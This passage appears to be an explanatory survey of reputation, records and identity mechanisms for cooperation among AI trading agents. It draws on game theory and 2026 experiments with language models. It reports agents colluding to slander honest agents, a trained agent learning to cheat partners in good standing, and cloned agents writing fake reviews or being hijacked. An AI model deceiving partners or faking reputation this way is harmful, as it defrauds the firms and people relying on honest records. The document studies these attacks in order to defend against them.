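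Hilbe and colleagues then let agents copy whichever strategy earned more. In each simulation, one of the leading eight competed with always helping and always defecting, and help gave the recipient five times what the helper lost. Agents used consistent standing 89% of the time. Among the other rules that produced any cooperation, the most used reached 30%, and four of the eight were used less than 1% of the time. These four give a good standing to a bad agent that refuses to help another bad agent, so defectors could improve their standing just by meeting each other.

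Even under consistent standing, agents cooperated less than 70% of the time once they misread more than 5% of acts, although all of them used the rule and saw every act. Agents always recovered from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors accumulated in the meantime.

A shared log removes this problem because everyone who consults it sees the same standing. An entry may still be wrong, but it is wrong for everyone, and cooperation can tolerate a 25% rate of such errors but not a 5% rate of private ones. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) notes that the original work on the leading eight in effect assumes a central authority that assigns everyone's standing. For AI agents, this could be a marketplace operator, which both firms would have to trust. If the same agents trade in two marketplaces with separate logs, the disagreements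 about standing return.

When agents cannot share a common log, finer reputation scores may help sustain cooperation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) proposes replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with a graded scale, so that one misread act need not change how an agent is treated.

### Groups with one bad member

Many deals involve more than two agents. Suppose the manufacturer, the supplier and a carrier can each pay 1 into a joint tracking system. The total paid in doubles in value, and all three share it equally, whether or not they paid. If all three pay, each gains 1. If only the carrier doesn't pay, it gains 4/3 and the other two gain 1/3 each.

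In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for stable rules in such groups. Each agent sees how many of the others are in good standing and decides whether to cooperate, and an observer then updates the agent's standing. A rule for three agents needs 12 verdicts, one for each combination of the agent's own standing, the number of partners in good standing and the agent's choice. They set each type of error at 2% and looked for combinations of rule and behaviour that no alternative behaviour could invade.

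Wei and colleagues found 656 stable combinations with some cooperation when the pool doubles. The number fell as cooperation became less productive, and 128 were left when the pool grew by only 10%. Those 128 had also been the most cooperative from the start, with over 90% of the highest possible payoff. They all follow a principle the researchers call "all good, help; one bad, halt". A good agent pays if all the others are good and withholds its payment if exactly one is bad.

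The manufacturer and the supplier stop paying even if only the carrier is bad, because otherwise the carrier would earn four times as much as each of them. By stopping, they give up 1/3 each and reduce the carrier's earnings by 4/3. Stopping only when all the others are bad would also match how the leading eight treat a single partner, but it would leave the carrier with its advantage. The principle fixes five of the 12 verdicts. The other seven can go either way, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. Those seven verdicts matter little because groups with several bad members are rare when the rule works.

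Clark and colleagues had reached a similar rule in 2020 for records of an agent's own moves, in games where an agent gives up less by contributing when others contribute too. Wei and colleagues checked groups of three and four, but the rule could cause greater losses in larger groups. If 5% of agents are in bad standing, a good agent has only good partners in 90% of groups of three but in 63% of groups of ten. A marketplace could reduce the loss by letting a group replace a member in bad standing before anyone contributes.

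Groups can also get stuck. Under 12 of the 128 combinations there is a tipping point. If the share of good agents falls below it, bad agents meet too few good ones to restore their standing, and the population slides until nearly everyone is bad. This happens only if the log marks good acts as bad much more often than the reverse. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend giving bad agents a fair chance to recover and limiting false accusations. (Two language models that they asked to judge such cases rarely approved of halting for one bad member.)

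### Why everyone may still defect

Even a perfect record of past conduct does not guarantee cooperation. If all other agents defect regardless of what the record shows, an agent that cooperates gains nothing from its good standing and loses 1 per deal. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium under every rule described here, as Wei and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, and Heller and Mohlin all point out.

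Agents can get out of this state only if a large group of them starts using the log together. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, with the payoffs used here and every record known, discriminators outperform defectors only if they make up more than (*n* + 1)/(2(*n* − 1)) of the population, where *n* is the average number of rounds. This threshold is 75% for 5 rounds, 61% for 10 and 51% for 100. A few careful firms that join an established market of cheats would therefore lose money, but the founders of a new marketplace could start above the threshold by admitting only agents whose firms agree to act on the log.

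## What language-model agents do with each other's records

The founders of a marketplace can ask firms to act on a shared log, but if a firm's agent runs on a language model, the model has to read each partner's record and decide how to respond. Experiments published in 2026 tested whether models do this well enough to sustain cooperation.

### Four games and five mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, the broadest comparison, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

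The four games were the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the public goods game, three agents can each pay 1 into a pool that grows by half and is split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2 and the other earns it minus 2, so each gains by undercutting the other until both charge 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns, and only the partner gains by not cooperating when the other does.

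Three of the mechanisms gave agents information about the past. With repeated play, an agent met the same partner every round and saw what both of them had done in the last three rounds. With records, it met a random partner each round and saw that partner's last three rounds. A fuller record also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it, and what those agents' own partners had done. In all three cases, agents were told in the prompt that there was an 80% chance of another round.

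The other two mechanisms changed what agents could do. A mediator plays for any agent that hands over its move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a well-designed mediator cooperates if both agents use it and defects if only one does, so using it is never worse than defecting. It works like a conditional label that nobody can fake, because the mediator makes the moves. A contract sets payments between the agents based on their moves. If a defector must pay its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

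### What the theory promises

In theory, all five mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that produces that outcome. Repeated play and records also require another round to be likely enough. The proof relies on the threat that agents will return to defecting once somebody breaks the agreed pattern.

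The experiment's settings allowed this threat to work. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gains 1 immediately. If partners can see the offence for three rounds and defect in response, the cheat loses 1 in each of those rounds that takes place, or 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 on average.

The guarantee is weaker for some mechanisms. With complete records that include partners' partners, agents can apply a standing rule, and punishing a cheat is in their own interest when the time comes. If records omit partners' partners or stop after three rounds, the proof shows only that no agent gains by being the first to break the pattern. Agents in repeated play also saw only three rounds, so the weaker guarantee can't explain why repeated play worked better than records.

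As with the reputation rules, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem does not establish whether agents will reach the outcomes it proves possible.

### What the models did

The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
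|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With no mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Records recovered less than a third of the possible gains from cooperation, while contracts recovered four fifths. Tewolde and colleagues had expected some mechanisms to work better than others, but the size of the gap surprised them because the theorem covers all five and requires only simple strategies. In the same prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine models tested by Kundu and colleagues cooperated fully when the similarity score was high enough.

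Records worked best in the trust game, where only one player can gain by cheating, and not at all in the traveller's dilemma. They also worked very well in a fifth game, a stag hunt, where nobody gains by cheating a cooperator. The simple record raised the average payoff in the stag hunt from 3.67 to 4.96 out of 5, more than any other mechanism did. The models could evidently use records to coordinate, but had trouble using them to keep cooperating when a player could gain by cheating.

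Competition between models helped the other mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switched to whichever models earned more. Average payoffs then rose to 0.99 with repeated play and to almost exactly 1 with mediators and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for records, because it requires a payoff for each pairing of models, and agents with records keep changing partners. So it is unknown whether competition would also help reputation.

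The results suggest that the manufacturer and the supplier would do better with an arrangement that changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable penalty for shipping the cheaper grade. Unlike a record, such an arrangement needs someone who can collect the penalty or act on their behalf.

### Why the records helped so little

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their choices. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other agents' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions with records, far more than under any other mechanism. They sometimes mentioned reciprocity in repeated play, but not when they had a stranger's record. These written reasons may not reflect what produced the decisions, but the choices show a similar pattern.

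The models punished defection more reliably than they rewarded cooperation. When a partner had just defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

As a rough calculation, suppose that partners look only at an agent's last move, and cooperate with probability *h* if it cooperated and *l* if it defected. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and, with an 80% chance of another round, raises its next payoff by 0.8 × 2 × (*h* − *l*) on average. Cooperating therefore raises its total payoff only if *h* − *l* is above 0.625. If partners cooperate with half of the cooperators and a tenth of the defectors, the agent gets back only 0.64 for every 1 it gives up. A selfish agent then does better by defecting, so partners' wariness can cause the defection they suspected.

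The comparison with newcomers may exaggerate the problem. Agents have no history only in the first round, before anybody has cheated them. By the second round, an agent may be wary because of its own experience, regardless of its new partner's record. But in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut their partners 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, so many records were bad from the start.

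The fuller record contains what an agent needs to tell a justified refusal from cheating, yet agents cooperated less with it than with the simple record in all four games, and the drop was largest in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra detail, or the way the prompt presented it, confused the models. People also tend to judge a stranger by simple rules. Wei and colleagues asked language models for moral judgements and found that the models moved towards punitive defection when given richer social information, although they were too forgiving of a single bad member in a group.

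Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round and the length of the records in the prisoner's dilemma. With simple records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. Theory predicts the opposite, since a longer future gives agents more reason to protect their reputations. Records of two rounds worked better than records of three, but records of four did no worse than three.

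These smaller differences are uncertain because the researchers ran each combination only three times. With simple records, the average payoff of the non-reasoning Gemini rose from 1.13 to 1.76 when the chance of another round fell from 80% to 70%, which is hard to explain except as noise. The large gap between records and the other mechanisms is much more reliable because it comes from over 50,000 decisions. It may still not hold for current models, since the six models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Claude and GPT-5.2 ran with little reasoning effort.

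### Agents that judge each other in public

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which records worked much better. Agents played the donation game, and no pair met twice. After each decision to help or refuse, the recipient wrote a public message about the donor, choosing a tone from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read all earlier messages before its next decision.

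Zhu and colleagues first worked out what selfish agents should do. If the game has a known last round, nobody should help in that round, so nobody has a reputation to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Without gossip, nobody should help even if the game has no end. With gossip and no end, cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents value a unit of payoff in the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as one in the current round. Nowak and Sigmund found the same ratio of cost to benefit for the share of partners who must know a record. In most of the experiments, the agents valued the next round at 99% of the current one.

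The table shows how often agents helped in the game without a known end. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

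The last three models varied a lot between runs. With a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when they had gossip, as they should in theory, while some of the others helped. The reasoning models also became more cooperative as the weight on future payoffs rose. In this setting, stronger reasoning made models respond more to incentives, which could raise or lower cooperation.

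Agents also used the messages to protect themselves. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. With most models, two defectors that colluded by praising each other and slandering honest agents still earned less than the honest agents.

### What the messages add to a record

In *CoopEval*, each agent interpreted a list of moves on its own, so two agents could reach different conclusions about the same partner. The messages in the gossip experiment included a verdict that every agent could read. An agent that saw harsh criticism of a donor could tell what had happened and that others would probably hold it against the donor.

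Zhu and colleagues tested a variation that supports this explanation, replacing the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. When the prompt didn't say which digit meant good conduct, cooperation dropped sharply. Even when it did, several models cooperated less than with full messages. A marketplace log may therefore work better if each entry gives a verdict and a short reason, such as "refused a partner in bad standing", instead of only listing moves. Tewolde and colleagues left the study of records with built-in norms like this to future work.

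Other differences between the two experiments make a direct comparison unreliable. Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models in the same game, whereas Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time, and agents on the same model may find it easier to settle on a common norm. The gossip prompt described each agent as rational and "far-sighted", and reminded donors that future agents would see what the recipient wrote. The runs were also short, and each agent decided only four times whether to help or refuse. Without gossip, agents knew nothing about strangers, so the main comparison doesn't show how much a plain log of moves would have achieved.

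In theory, a small bribe could also be enough to change a recipient's message. In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues describe, a recipient's own payoff doesn't depend on what it writes, so it gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

### Learning what a reputation is worth

Nobody had trained the language models in these experiments to manage a reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient*, published in May, tested whether an agent can learn to do so from its own payoff alone. The learner consists of neural networks much simpler than a language model. One network sets how much the learner gives a partner, from nothing to the full amount, and another sets what it reports about partners that gave it something. At the start, the reports mean nothing to the learner.

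Learning is hard because the reward for helping arrives late and through other agents. If the learner gives more, its partner writes a better report, which raises the learner's reputation and leads a later partner to give it more. Ordinary trial-and-error methods learn only from the final reward, which many other agents' decisions have also affected. In the experiments, four such methods settled on giving everyone the same amount in every case where the best policy depended on the partner's reputation.

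The new method calculates the effect of each link between giving help and receiving it later. The learner watches the other agents' public behaviour and models how each one responds. It can then estimate how much a unit of help improves the report, how much the report improves the learner's reputation, and how much a better reputation increases later help. If these rates are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, a unit of help brings back 0.56 units. If each unit is worth 2 to the agent that receives it and takes 1 from the agent that gives it, the learner gets back 1.12 for each 1 it gives up, so it should give more. The full method adds up the effects of all such chains, including those that run through several other agents.

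In the main test, the learner played with one agent that always defected and another that gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good. The learner had to build its own reputation and praise the cooperative agent enough to keep it generous. It earned 99% of what full cooperation would have brought. When each pair met only once in each role, as strangers in a marketplace might, the share fell to 79%. The learner still used reputations to decide whom to help, but it wrote the same report about everyone, because its reports no longer had much effect on its payoff. In a separate test with up to 30 agents, in which all the others used stern judging, the learner earned 93% to 95% of the reference payoff.

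The other agents followed fixed rules throughout, so the study shows that a learner can fit into a community with a working norm, but not that a group of learners would develop one. The method also doesn't make an agent honest. A firm that trained its agent this way would get one that protects its reputation only as far as doing so is profitable. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that used stern judging, the learner discovered that it could sometimes cheat partners in good standing and still come out ahead.

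### Results with somewhat newer models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. Beforehand, the prompt described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly based on a questionnaire. The partner's script was either generous or exploitative, regardless of the description.

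The models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with those described as competitive. The partner's actual play mattered far more, as the models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones. This fits the gap between repeated play and records in *CoopEval*, where models also responded much more strongly to what a partner did to them than to what they were told about that partner. However, a one-word description is closer to a label than to a record of past deals, so the newer study doesn't test whether models have become better at reading records.

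Evidence from people is a poor guide to how the models will respond. *CoopEval* cites a 2001 experiment in which people tended to give more when help was returned indirectly than directly, but that experiment used a different form of indirect reciprocity, in which those who receive help pass it on. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model tested either didn't cooperate at all or cooperated far more than people, who typically cooperate 20% to 50% of the time in prisoner's dilemma studies.

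The models also differ in ways that a partner could exploit. In the last round against a generous partner, when cheating could no longer have consequences, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the prompt had described the partner as cooperative, but cooperated less reliably if the prompt had described the partner as competitive. A manufacturer whose supplier's agent runs on GPT-5.2 might therefore benefit from not announcing which order will be the last.

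## False identities and false reviews

A record of past conduct deters an agent from cheating only if the agent has to keep its name and can't write the record itself. Suppose a supplier's agent ships a cheaper grade than the buyer ordered and gets a bad entry in the marketplace's log. The supplier can register the same agent under a new name, which security researchers call whitewashing. It can also keep the name and register fifty more agents, all of which report excellent deals with the first. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to gain influence or fake a reputation. The fifty agents can also post false complaints about a competitor.

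### Why newcomers have to pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how the ability to change names freely affects cooperation. In their model, a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. The payoffs are those used here, each reduced by 1. After each round, some players leave and the same number join. Everyone can see how each name has behaved, but a player with a new name looks exactly like a real newcomer.

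If names were permanent, agents could cooperate with everyone except those who had just broken the rules. If new names are free, an agent can cheat for a payoff of 3, take a new name and meet its next partner as a trusted newcomer. It can do this in every deal, while honest agents get at most 2.

The remedy is to give newcomers worse terms than established agents. Suppose a newcomer must cooperate in its first deal while its established partner defects. The newcomer gets 0 instead of 2 in that deal, then 2 in each later one. An established agent that cheats gains 1 immediately but must start again as a newcomer, so it loses 2 in its next deal. If agents leave the market with probability *α* after each deal, the expected loss is 2(1 − *α*), so cheating is a net loss on average as long as *α* is below one half.

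Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. The newcomer loses 2 and its partner gains 1, so each arrival lowers the total payoff by 1. If a tenth of all agents are new in each round, the average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.9. Refusing to deal with newcomers lowers the total payoff more, by 4 per arrival. Both sides then get 1 instead of 2, and because the newcomer loses only 1 each time, established agents have to refuse it twice to deter a cheat.

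Friedman and Resnick prove that a large population can't do much better than this if players occasionally make mistakes or a few of them are malicious. Without mistakes, everyone could trust newcomers, because a single defection by anyone would make all players defect forever. But under that threat, one typing error would end all cooperation. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar conclusion for agents that judge partners by their records. Such agents can defeat whitewashers only if they rarely cooperate with strangers, which makes everyone worse off.

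A marketplace can make newcomers start with small orders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests capping the value of an untrusted agent's transactions and having someone oversee them. A marketplace can also charge an entry fee and let its members trust newcomers immediately. The fee has to exceed what an agent can gain by cheating before its bad record catches up with it. If cheating gains 1 per deal, that amount is 1 when the log updates after every deal and 10 when it updates after ten. The fee isn't wasted, since someone else receives it, but it keeps out honest agents that expect to earn less than the fee.

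### Which formulas resist invented names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all participants have similar resources. For example, a network could make each identity solve a hard puzzle, but a firm with a hundred times the usual computing power could still run a hundred identities. An authority can stop the attack completely only if it gives each participant exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this.

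A marketplace that can't prevent false identities may still be able to make them useless. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no reputation formula can do this if it uses only the pattern of reviews and treats all agents alike. A cheat can copy the marketplace with invented agents, so that one of its own holds the same position in the copy as the most respected agent holds in the original. The pattern of reviews around both is the same, so the formula has to give them the same score. Formulas that start from a particular agent's relationships can resist the attack, because the copy isn't connected to that agent.

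*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds scores of this kind from payments alone. Its dataset contains 66 million payments, with a median value of one cent, made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. Suppose the manufacturer has paid 60 to a supplier it knows, and another buyer has paid 40 to that supplier and 100 to a new one. The new supplier gets a score of 40, the smallest of the three payments in the chain. A cheat can invent the other buyer and have it pay the cheat's own agent any amount, losing only the transaction fee. But to give that agent a score of 40, the invented buyer must also spend 40 with a supplier the manufacturer already uses.

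In the strictest version, no score can exceed what the manufacturer has paid to all its known suppliers, and many candidates tie at that maximum. Ramji and colleagues therefore loosened the formula. In tests on 813 buyers, the best version ranked first the provider that the buyer chose next 23.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of customers. Manipulating it would cost an attacker 20% of the target buyer's total spending, compared with 0.9% for a formula that counts shared customers. The real cost may be lower, since the attacker also receives whatever it bought. New suppliers are still at a disadvantage, because they get no score until one of their customers has also paid a supplier that the manufacturer already uses.

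### Why software agents make both attacks easier

A person who wants fifty false identities has to run fifty accounts and make them sound different. A supplier can copy its AI agent fifty times in seconds, and each copy can trade, write its own reviews and answer questions about them. If one copy gets a bad reputation, the supplier can replace it with another that has the same skills. Only the name is lost, whereas a human fraudster who starts again also loses customers and habits.

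A firm may have good reasons to run a separate copy of an agent for every customer, so the number of copies is not by itself evidence of fraud. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Those figures don't measure how many of the agents were set up to deceive anyone, but they show that a reader who counts agents may be counting the same person many times. Reid and colleagues add that an attacker can also take over other people's agents and speak through them, which would defeat a check on who registered each agent.

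### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many computers. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone who pays a transaction fee can register an agent in its identity registry and get a numbered token that links to a file describing the agent's services. Owners can transfer the token, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good record along with its name.

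In the feedback registry, an account can rate an agent by posting a number, two tags such as "uptime" and an optional link to evidence. An agent's owner and operators can't rate it from their own accounts, but they can open another account to do so. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet in use in May. The standard leaves filtering out false reviews to whoever reads them.

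*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
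| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median fee for posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations contained little more than a number. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, and a single stock description of a trading agent accounted for 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Even the agents in the table's second row only declared a service, which doesn't prove that it worked. Registrations had passed 550,000 by October, but that total is a poor measure of how many agents are operating.

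The reviews were also hard to interpret. Some reviewers rated agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same tag, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

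Capping each review at 100 would stop this, but a cheat could still post several reviews. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten more of 100 to reach an average of 90, which costs 2.7 cents in fees on Base. The median agent needed only one. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents, 259 times the fee for one review.

### How the reviewers were flagged

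A new blockchain account needs some currency to pay its first fee, and the ledger shows which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back through these first payments and flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source. They also joined trails across the three blockchains when the same account appeared on more than one.

This rule can flag honest strangers. Two people may share a source only because they withdrew their first coins from the same exchange. The rule excludes sources that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but an exchange can pay out from an ordinary account. A company that gives starting money to its customers' agents would also make the agents look like one group.

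Tracing who funded each account can also miss cheats, because a careful one can fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. When Xiong and colleagues looked separately at accounts funded through contracts, they found a group of 80 on Base that one operator had paid for. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again.

Coordinated reviews can lower scores as well as raise them, and some may not be fraudulent. Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. One source on BNB Smart Chain had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews, nearly three quarters of all reviews on that blockchain, and most of these gave a score of 70. A company that rates agents automatically from 20 accounts could produce the same pattern,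 but its thousands of reviews would still represent only one opinion.

The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore uncertain, and the one for BNB Smart Chain covers just 45 accounts. Other evidence of weak reviews doesn't depend on the flagging. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made a payment of the type x402 uses. The study doesn't show that anyone lost money by relying on these scores.

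### Payments, limits and deposits

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. The registry has to do the checking itself. On Base, anyone can type in a proof of payment, so reviews that claimed one were as likely to come from flagged reviewers as reviews that did not.

Even a real payment proves little if the same firm owns both accounts, because the firm gets its money back. A marketplace can make such sales expensive by charging a commission. At 5%, a false sale of 100 costs the cheat 5, but honest traders pay the same rate. Public payment records also reveal who buys from whom, which the manufacturer may want to hide from competitors. A rule that only paying customers may leave reviews excludes agents that exchange help for free.

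A registry can also limit how much one reviewer affects a score. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A registry could count only one of these ratings, or use the median instead of the average, so that a cheat would need about half of all reviews to control the score. But agents on Base have only about four reviews each, and five false ones, enough to outnumber them, cost 1.35 cents. Limits have little effect unless they apply to the person or firm behind the accounts. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping accounts by their source of funds, but this would also discard reviews from some honest customers who share a source.

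A deposit that an agent loses if it cheats is a deterrent even if the agent plans to change its name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) explains why reputation alone may not be enough to prevent cheating. A better reputation brings in larger orders, so the agent has more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

Suppose an agent earns a fee of 10% on the money that customers entrust to it, could steal 80% of that money, and would spend 100 on starting again. If it holds 100, it earns 10 honestly and would lose 20 by stealing. If it holds 1,000, stealing would gain it 700, compared with an honest fee of 100. If tying up money costs the agent 5% of the amount, the marketplace would have to demand a deposit of about 630 to remove this temptation, which would cost an honest agent almost a third of its fee. The calculation ignores future business, which would reduce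 the deposit needed. Gatta and colleagues also stress that a larger deposit makes cheating less attractive but honest work less profitable. Somebody also has to decide when an agent has cheated, and a dishonest customer may accuse an honest agent.

### Trust that flows only along real relationships

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes to limit how much money a false reputation can attract. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to agents it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller can carry the full amount, and the payment reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback. After a good review, the reserved trust becomes available again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount paid. After a bad review, the reserved trust is lost.

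Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of credit to a cheat. The cheat can invent 10,000 agents that trust each other without limit, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through one of those two links. Honest buyers can therefore have at most 20 units at risk at any one time. This limit held in simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, while under two simple scoring rules the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

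New sellers must pay a non-refundable fee to get an equal amount of trust from a founding member, so a cheat that pays 5 and steals 5 gains nothing. The fee is another form of dues. Somebody also has to choose the founding members, which brings back some of the central authority that Douceur considered necessary.

Each payment costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum in common cases, which is reasonable for an order of components but too much for a one-cent data query. Many honest payments would also fail at first. On a network of 1,055 accounts that Zhang and colleagues derived from Ethereum transactions, at most half of the test payments went through, and 44% could not have gone through under any routing rule. On denser artificial networks, nearly all succeeded.

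The limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If the supplier's agent honestly completes ten orders of 5, the manufacturer's trust in it grows by 50, and the agent can then cheat on an order of 50. Bad service that the buyer doesn't notice before the deadline doesn't reduce trust, so a cheat can repeat it. Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by leaving unfair bad reviews, though with chains of up to ten links they can destroy at most nine times what they have paid to honest agents.

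### Separate records for separate kinds of work

An agent can also mislead without false reviews, by collecting easy successes. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each kind of task, in which strict checks count for more than weak ones. In its example, one agent has fixed bugs in 500 programs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has fixed bugs in only 50, but has also completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, according to human experts. A single score would favour the first agent for a security audit, while separate records would favour the second.

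Requiring an expert to approve each review makes false reviews more expensive, and Chishti and colleagues would assign the experts at random so that agents can't choose friendly ones. But expert reviews cost money, and dividing an agent's record by type of task leaves less evidence for each type and makes even an agent with a long history a newcomer whenever it takes on a new kind of work. Chishti and colleagues leave the treatment of newcomers open and have not tested the design. The design also needs an agreed list of task types and a way to compare how strict different checks are.

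### Names that belong to a legal person

The most direct fix is to attach every record to a registered company or an identified person. All copies of the supplier's agent would then share one record, and their praise for each other would not count. The supplier could still set up another company, but that takes much longer than opening an account and leaves documents that a court can follow. Attaching records this way also helps with a threat described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), that an agent's owner may deny responsibility for what it did.

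A marketplace that requires legal names turns away individuals without the right documents and firms in countries whose registers it can't check. It also reveals what each member buys. Friedman and Resnick warn that some online groups, such as support forums for people with AIDS, could not exist under this rule.

They propose a compromise, in which an authority checks who each participant is and gives it exactly one pseudonym for each marketplace. Standard encryption techniques prevent anyone from connecting the pseudonym to the participant's real name. The manufacturer would then know that the supplier has only one record in this marketplace, but not which firm the record belongs to. It could refuse to deal with a cheat again but couldn't sue it, so for a large order it would probably still want a legal name. A firm with an undeserved bad record also couldn't start again under a new pseudonym,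 so the marketplace needs a way to correct false entries.

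## What agents gain and lose by reading each other's code

An agent that can read its partner's code can judge the partner without knowing its name or record. A cheat can take a new name in seconds, but if it keeps the same program, anyone who reads the program can still see what it will do. In theory, agents that read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once and nobody else hears about it.

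### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. A computer gives each program the text of the other and then runs both. Tennenholtz (2004) proposed in *Program Equilibrium* that both firms submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Comparing two texts doesn't require running either program, so neither has to work out what the other would do.

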